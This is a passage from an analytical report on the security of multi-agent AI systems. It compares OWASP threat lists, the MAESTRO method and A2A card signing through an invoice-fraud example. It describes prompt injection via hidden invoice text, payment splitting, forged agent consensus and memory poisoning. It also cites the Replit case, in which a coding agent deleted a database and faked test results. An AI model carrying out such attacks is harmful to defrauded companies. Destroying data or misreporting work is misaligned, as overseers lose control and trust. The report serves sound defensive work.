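Each threat comes with short attack scenarios, which are probably the most useful part for an engineer. In one scenario for T14, an attacker sends a request back and forth between two agents until one grants it because it assumes the other has already checked it. This could happen in the invoice system if the payment agent accepted any order the orchestrator had validated, while the orchestrator counted an order as validated once the payment agent had accepted a draft of it.

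In a scenario for T13, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents, so that each approves a part and no person reviews the whole. For example, if the employee's limit is 10,000 euros, a rogue orchestrator could split a payment of 18,400 euros into two of 9,200. A limit on each invoice would catch this, but a limit on each payment would not.

A "playbook" lists 20 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to all three threats. The table grades the main measures on the four-degree scale.

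| Measure | Problem | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate and encrypt all messages between agents | Identity | 3 (mechanism) |
| Detect blocked agents that return under another identity | Identity | 2 (control) |
| Limit contact between agents according to their roles | Authority | 2 (control) |
| Flag actions that one agent refuses and another later approves | Authority | 4 (test) |
| Require several agents to agree on high-risk actions | Content | 2 (control) |
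| Score how far each agent can be trusted | Content | 3 (mechanism) |
| Set rate limits and quotas for each agent | Spread of failures | 3 (mechanism) |
| Cut off a rogue agent, along with its messages and memory | Spread of failures | 3 (mechanism) |
| Log messages between agents and flag unusual requests | Reconstruction | 3 (mechanism) |

Several of these measures closely resemble controls in Singapore's Addendum. However, OWASP calls for authentication of all messages between agents, while the Addendum recommends it "if needed".

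The measure on reversed refusals is unusual and easy to test. For example, the payment agent might refuse an order because the account number is not on record, and the orchestrator might then have the record changed and send the order again. The sequence looks abnormal in the log even though each step looks ordinary. A tester can stage this sequence and see whether anyone gets an alert.

Trust scores are less convincing. If the invoice reader has reported correctly on 3,000 invoices, it will have an excellent score when the poisoned one arrives. The score falls only after someone discovers a failure, and by then the money may be gone.

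Four of the nine preventive measures depend on agents agreeing with or validating one another, but two of the scenarios for T12 are attacks on that process. In one, the attacker forges messages so that the agents seem to have reached a consensus. In the other, the attacker provokes artificial disagreements until the group can't solve problems reliably. Authentication would expose the forged messages, but disagreements are harder to deal with. If a company holds every disputed payment, for example, an attacker can stop payments by causing disputes.

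### A familiar invoice under another heading

OWASP also describes an attack much like the white-text attack. Hidden instructions cause a business assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the transfer. OWASP lists this scenario under T15, human manipulation. In the invoice system, a payment agent does the employee's job, so a company might skip T15, reasoning that there is no human to manipulate.

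The measures listed for T15 would not help much. They include monitoring the assistant, restricting its tools and filtering its responses, but not checking the account number against the supplier's record. The playbook on tools has a better defence, which is to require explicit user approval whenever an agent uses a financial function.

Threats to MCP and A2A are also easy to miss. T16 covers abuse of these protocols, such as a malicious agent manipulating an A2A exchange so that the system deletes data without the user's consent. T16 comes under the question about tools, not the one about several agents, and its defences are in the playbooks on tools and identity. A team should therefore work through all six questions, even if it only wants to secure the links between its agents.

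### A list of ten risks and its evidence

In December 2025, OWASP published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entries that matter most for groups of agents are insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10).

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI07 as covering messages that lack authentication or protection. The messages in the white-text attack have both, so a company could fix everything under ASI07 and still pay the attacker. The attack better fits ASI01, which covers malicious content that alters an agent's decisions. It becomes a case of ASI08 as the false report moves down the chain.

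OWASP (2025) presents the ten risks as drawn from the experience of the first organisations to use agents, not from theory. Its announcement cites an attack on Google's Gemini as an example of memory poisoning and an incident at the software company Replit as an example of rogue agents. But it gives no example to support its claim that spoofed messages "misdirected entire clusters" of agents.

The Replit incident involved one coding agent, which deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. It shows that an agent can go badly wrong, but not how a rogue agent affects other agents. The longer threat list puts the same incident under supply chain attacks, so an incident's classification can differ between lists.

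The number T16 also has more than one meaning. The threat list uses it for abuse of protocols, while *Case Studies*, part of a separate online adaptation of OWASP's work, uses it for a model that treats identical expense claims differently. *Threat Taxonomy*, from the same adaptation, warns that its numbers from T16 upwards are not official. A customer whose supplier claims to have "covered T16" should ask for the name of the threat and the edition of the list.

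### Seven layers

Threat modelling applies a general list of threats to a particular system to work out how an attacker could get in, what harm would follow and which controls would prevent it.

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO, a threat modeling method for AI agents, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry consortium. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: the models, the data, the agent software and its protocols, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the "ecosystem" in which agents interact. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers.

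OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's threat list to systems of several agents. The guide uses MAESTRO, according to HackerNoob Tips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, and one of its attacks crosses three layers. An attacker poisons a shared knowledge base, agents read the false information, and they spread it in messages to other agents. The white-text attack works the same way, with an invoice in place of the knowledge base.

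According to *Case Studies*, the guide has three case studies, but only one covers a system of several agents. It concerns ElizaOS, software for agents that trade on blockchains. In one scenario, several agents react independently to the same market signals and cause a token's price to crash, although none of them sends a false message. The guide recommends hard spending limits and circuit breakers because blockchain transactions are irreversible.

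*Case Studies* also draws the general conclusion that preventive controls should not depend on whether a language model complies. This is a good principle, and it counts against the parts of OWASP's playbook in which agents vote on, validate or score one another.

### A poisoned message from attack to defence

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) applied the method to A2A in the same month that Google published the protocol. It describes 14 threats and gives the weakness, attack path, risk and mitigations for all but one. Two of the threats concern poisoned messages.

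| | Data poisoning in a message (T2.1) | Message injection (T3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Data | Agent software and protocols |
| Weakness | Too little validation of the data in a message | Too little validation, and no protection of the message's integrity |
| Attack path | The attacker sends malicious text, files or structured data | The attacker alters a message's content or metadata |
| Risk | High: medium-high likelihood, high impact | High: high likelihood, potentially high impact |
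| Mitigations | Strict validation, least privilege, tracking of the data's origin | Digital signatures, input validation, content filters |

These numbers belong to Huang and Habler's own scheme and have nothing to do with T2 and T3 in OWASP's list.

An engineer applying the first column to the invoice system needs to know that an A2A message consists of "parts", which can be text, files or structured data. Huang and Habler recommend validating text with a content filter, files with an integrity check, and structured data with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each may contain.

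A schema could keep the new bank details out of the invoice reader's message, but a content filter would probably let them through, so the type of part matters more than the quality of the filter. Huang and Habler do not rank the three types, whereas IMDA prefers structured formats to free text.

Their advice on the data's origin is more specific than the Five Eyes agencies' call for source references. They recommend recording the identity of each agent that sent the data and any changes that agent made to it. Payment software could use this record for taint tracing.

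The mitigations for message injection include requiring signatures from several trusted agents. This would stop one compromised agent from ordering a payment alone. But in the white-text attack, the invoice reader and the orchestrator would both sign the order. As with consensus voting, the second signature helps only if the signer does not depend on the invoice.

### Where the trace starts too late

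In Huang and Habler's attack paths, the attacker sends or alters an A2A message. In the white-text case, the attacker only emails an invoice to the company. To describe the whole attack, an engineer would have to combine three of Huang and Habler's threats: crafted input that makes a model write a false message (T1.1), poisoned data in that message (T2.1), and a compromised agent that harms others (T7.1).

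Huang and Habler give two examples of attacks that cross layers, but each is a single sentence without its own risk rating or mitigations. An engineer who worked through the 14 threats one at a time could find a defence against each and never test the route from the invoice to the bank. One remedy is to start from the harm, such as a payment into the wrong account, and trace back through every message that could have contributed to it.

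Delegation gets the least attention. "Abuse of delegated authority" is the only threat without an attack path or a risk rating, and it has three mitigations of a few words each: explicit user consent, detailed auditing and strict token validation. The threat of a malicious server impersonating a trusted company has ten. An academic paper, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), also lists unsafe delegation among the gaps in OWASP's guide.

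A poisoned message can also do harm after the task has ended. *Threat Taxonomy* notes that an agent may store what it reads in an A2A message, so a malicious agent can plant lasting false information. If the orchestrator saved the note "supplier has changed banks", it could send next month's payment to the attacker too, even if that month's invoice was clean. The test for a lasting memory in Onboarder would also reveal this problem.

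### How A2A protects an agent card

Anyone who can change an agent card can redirect messages to another server or remove the login requirement, as AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains. Version 1.0 of A2A has a standard way to sign cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes in a guide with sample code. For the repair shop and its parts supplier, it would work roughly like this:

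1. The supplier's software converts the card to a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing. Otherwise, a harmless extra space would make the signature invalid.
2. It signs this version with the supplier's private key and attaches the signature to the card.
3. The shop's software downloads the card, converts it to the same form and fetches the supplier's public key.
4. It checks the signature, and reports an error if anyone has changed the card.

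Because the signature stays with the card, the shop can also check a card that it saved last month or received through a registry.

How much protection this gives depends on two decisions that A2A leaves to the shop. The first is whether to require signed cards. A2A recommends them but does not require them, according to SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security*. If the shop's software accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can leave the signature out instead of forging it.

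The second decision is which keys to trust. The signature can include a web address for the public key. If the shop's software accepts any address, an attacker can pass the check by signing a false card with a new key and publishing that key on their own website. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from a company that sells software for controlling traffic between programs, therefore advises operators to decide in advance which issuers to accept, how to get their keys and what to do when someone revokes a key or card.

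The shop can turn this into a degree 4 test with three false cards: one without a signature, one altered after signing, and one with a valid signature from an unknown key. The shop's software passes only if it rejects all three.

Security companies disagree about whether optional signatures are a flaw in A2A. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, written about version 0.3, counts unsigned cards among the protocol's own problems. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, which credits a "coordination team" from Google, attributes the critical risks to how people implement and use A2A.

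Agents on one company's server may not need signed cards, but the case for leaving signatures optional is much weaker when the agents belong to different organisations. A2A could require signatures between organisations without burdening internal systems. Until it does, Semgrep's view is more useful to a buyer, because a product can conform to A2A and still accept a false card.

### Permissions outside the protocol

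A valid signature on a card does not determine what the agent may do. According to SecureW2, A2A has no authorisation framework, so each developer has to decide which agents may use which skills. SecureW2 recommends OAuth tokens that are valid only for particular skills.

Like the narrow token in the NIST example, this could stop the white-text attack, but only if the payment agent offered "pay an invoice" and "change a supplier's record" as separate skills rather than one broad skill called "handle supplier payments". The protection therefore depends on how the developer divides the agent's work into skills, which A2A does not prescribe.

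A2A messages also do not contain the user's identity. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that programs send login details separately, through standard web methods such as OAuth. So if the employee may approve only up to 10,000 euros, that limit has to be sent in a token alongside the message, as in the sequence based on NIST's concept paper. A company that logs only the A2A messages can later see what the orchestrator ordered but not for whom. It should also log the user and the permissions from each token, but not the token itself, which a thief could use.

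Version 1.0 added support for mutual TLS in the card's security settings and removed an outdated OAuth method, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. The new setting lets an agent announce that it requires mutual TLS, but the company's servers still have to enforce it.

Older versions of a protocol can remain in use for a long time. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that the connector moved from version 0.3 of the protocol to version 1.0 only in August 2026. While both versions are in use, an attacker might get two agents to use the older, less secure one, which Huang and Habler call a downgrade attack. A company can test for this by offering its agent a connection in a version the company has banned.

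More advice should follow, because A2A's roadmap includes security and deployment best practices, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

### What vendors' instructions add and assume

Vendors can be precise in ways that a government agency can't. The MuleSoft notes for November 2026 name a vulnerable data-compression component and the version that fixes it. An agency's advice to install security updates covers the same problem, but an administrator can act on MuleSoft's notes the same day. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide shows developers which functions to call to sign or check a card.

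Vendors' instructions also tend to make it easy to connect agents. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced support for A2A 1.0 in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. A developer can replace a local agent with a remote one without changing the code that calls it, and can make an internal agent available to outside partners with a few more lines of code.

This saves work, but it also lets a system's trust boundary move while most of its code stays the same. If the invoice company replaced its own invoice reader with another firm's, its invoices would leave the company and its payments would depend on an agent it could not inspect. A review that covers only changes to the orchestrator's code might miss the replacement. The company should treat every agent's address as a security setting that nobody can change without approval.

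The opposite change, opening an internal agent to partners, has its own risk. The developer may have built the agent assuming that only colleagues would send it requests, so it now needs permission checks it previously lacked.

Cloud vendors also offer identity services for agents, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which give a company one place to register an agent and withdraw its access. OWASP warns that these lasting identities are valuable targets for attackers. In one of its scenarios, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to enter several company systems directly. Safeguards in the agent's conversations do not stop this, because the attacker never talks to the agent. The attacker keeps this access until someone revokes or replaces the identity.

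An identity service works best when one company manages all the agents. If the repair shop used Microsoft's service and its supplier used another vendor's, the shop could block the supplier's agent from its own systems, but it would have to rely on the supplier to report the theft and revoke the agent's identity.

### When human approval becomes a formality

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry initiative, approved a set of security principles for agentic systems on 14 July 2025 (CoSAI, 2025). In May 2026, it announced two further papers, one of them on agent identity (CoSAI, *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research*, 2026).

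CoSAI differs from the Five Eyes agencies mainly in how it presents human approval. The agencies recommend it for high-stakes actions. In its announcement of the principles, CoSAI warns that relying too much on people causes delays and "control fatigue", and can turn a good safeguard into "security theater".

The warning suits agent vendors, since every approval makes an agent slower and less attractive to customers. It is still correct when people must approve many actions, such as 300 payments a day. But if the company requires approval only when a supplier's bank details change, two ten-minute phone calls a month may be enough. The disagreement is mostly about how many actions need approval, which the company can settle by counting them.

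An attacker may try to increase the number of approval requests until reviewers approve one without proper scrutiny, a threat OWASP lists as T10. A circuit breaker that counts changes to bank details would also help against this.

OWASP also suggests having AI write short explanations to help reviewers decide faster. This is risky when the explanation comes from the same chain as the request, because it may repeat the attacker's story and speed up the approval. Ordinary software should instead show the clerk the account number on record next to the new one.

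### Who writes the industry's advice

Consortia rely on volunteers and on members with products or services to sell. Their contributors overlap, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's author pages. Huang, who introduced MAESTRO, heads a company that offers AI training and consulting. He also co-chairs working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, is a core contributor to OWASP's list of risks for language models, and previously took part in a public working group at NIST. Habler works for the software company Intuit and co-leads part of OWASP's work on agents.

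People who work in more than one group bring experience from one to another, but this overlap also means that two consortia that agree may not have reached their conclusions independently. The same caution applies when consortia and governments agree. For example, Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, presented OWASP's view of multi-agent risks at NIST in January 2026.

Employees of large vendors also write in a private capacity. Narajala (2025), who works at Amazon Web Services, wrote a security analysis of A2A with co-authors including a Google employee. He states that the work is unrelated to his position.

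Security companies can use a published list of risks to sell products. Palo Alto Networks collaborated with OWASP on agent security, and the company's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* carries the branding of its Prisma product line. This commercial interest does not make the risks less real, but a vendor has little reason to recommend a measure that requires no product, such as having a clerk release payments. It also has little reason to suggest, as the Five Eyes agencies do, that a customer consider dropping a low-value process.

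The main reply to these doubts is that industry sees deployments first. CoSAI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure at two in the morning and proposes a repair before an engineer picks up the phone. The example is a composite based on what technically advanced companies do. An agency without access to such companies would struggle to describe how their agents work together.

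*Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026), written by staff at Anthropic and IBM, mentions an agent integration that gave an attacker access to more than 700 Salesforce customer environments for ten days without setting off an alert. For the repair shop, this is a better warning than a general statement that third-party agents carry risks, because it shows how many customers one trusted connection between organisations can expose.

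The reply is strongest where authors describe incidents that others can investigate. It is weaker for a composite incident, which outsiders cannot check, and it hardly applies to Huang and Habler's analysis, since few companies can have used A2A in the month it appeared. Leath and Huang (2026) report in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that security teams' threat models lag behind the agents already in use, but they base this on their conversations with those teams.

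Experience also cannot reveal attacks that have not happened yet, so *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* starts from what is mathematically or physically possible instead of past incidents. This approach can identify a threat early but cannot show how common it is. For that, consortia would have to collect figures from their members, such as how many systems they examined, how many had received a poisoned message, and which control detected it.
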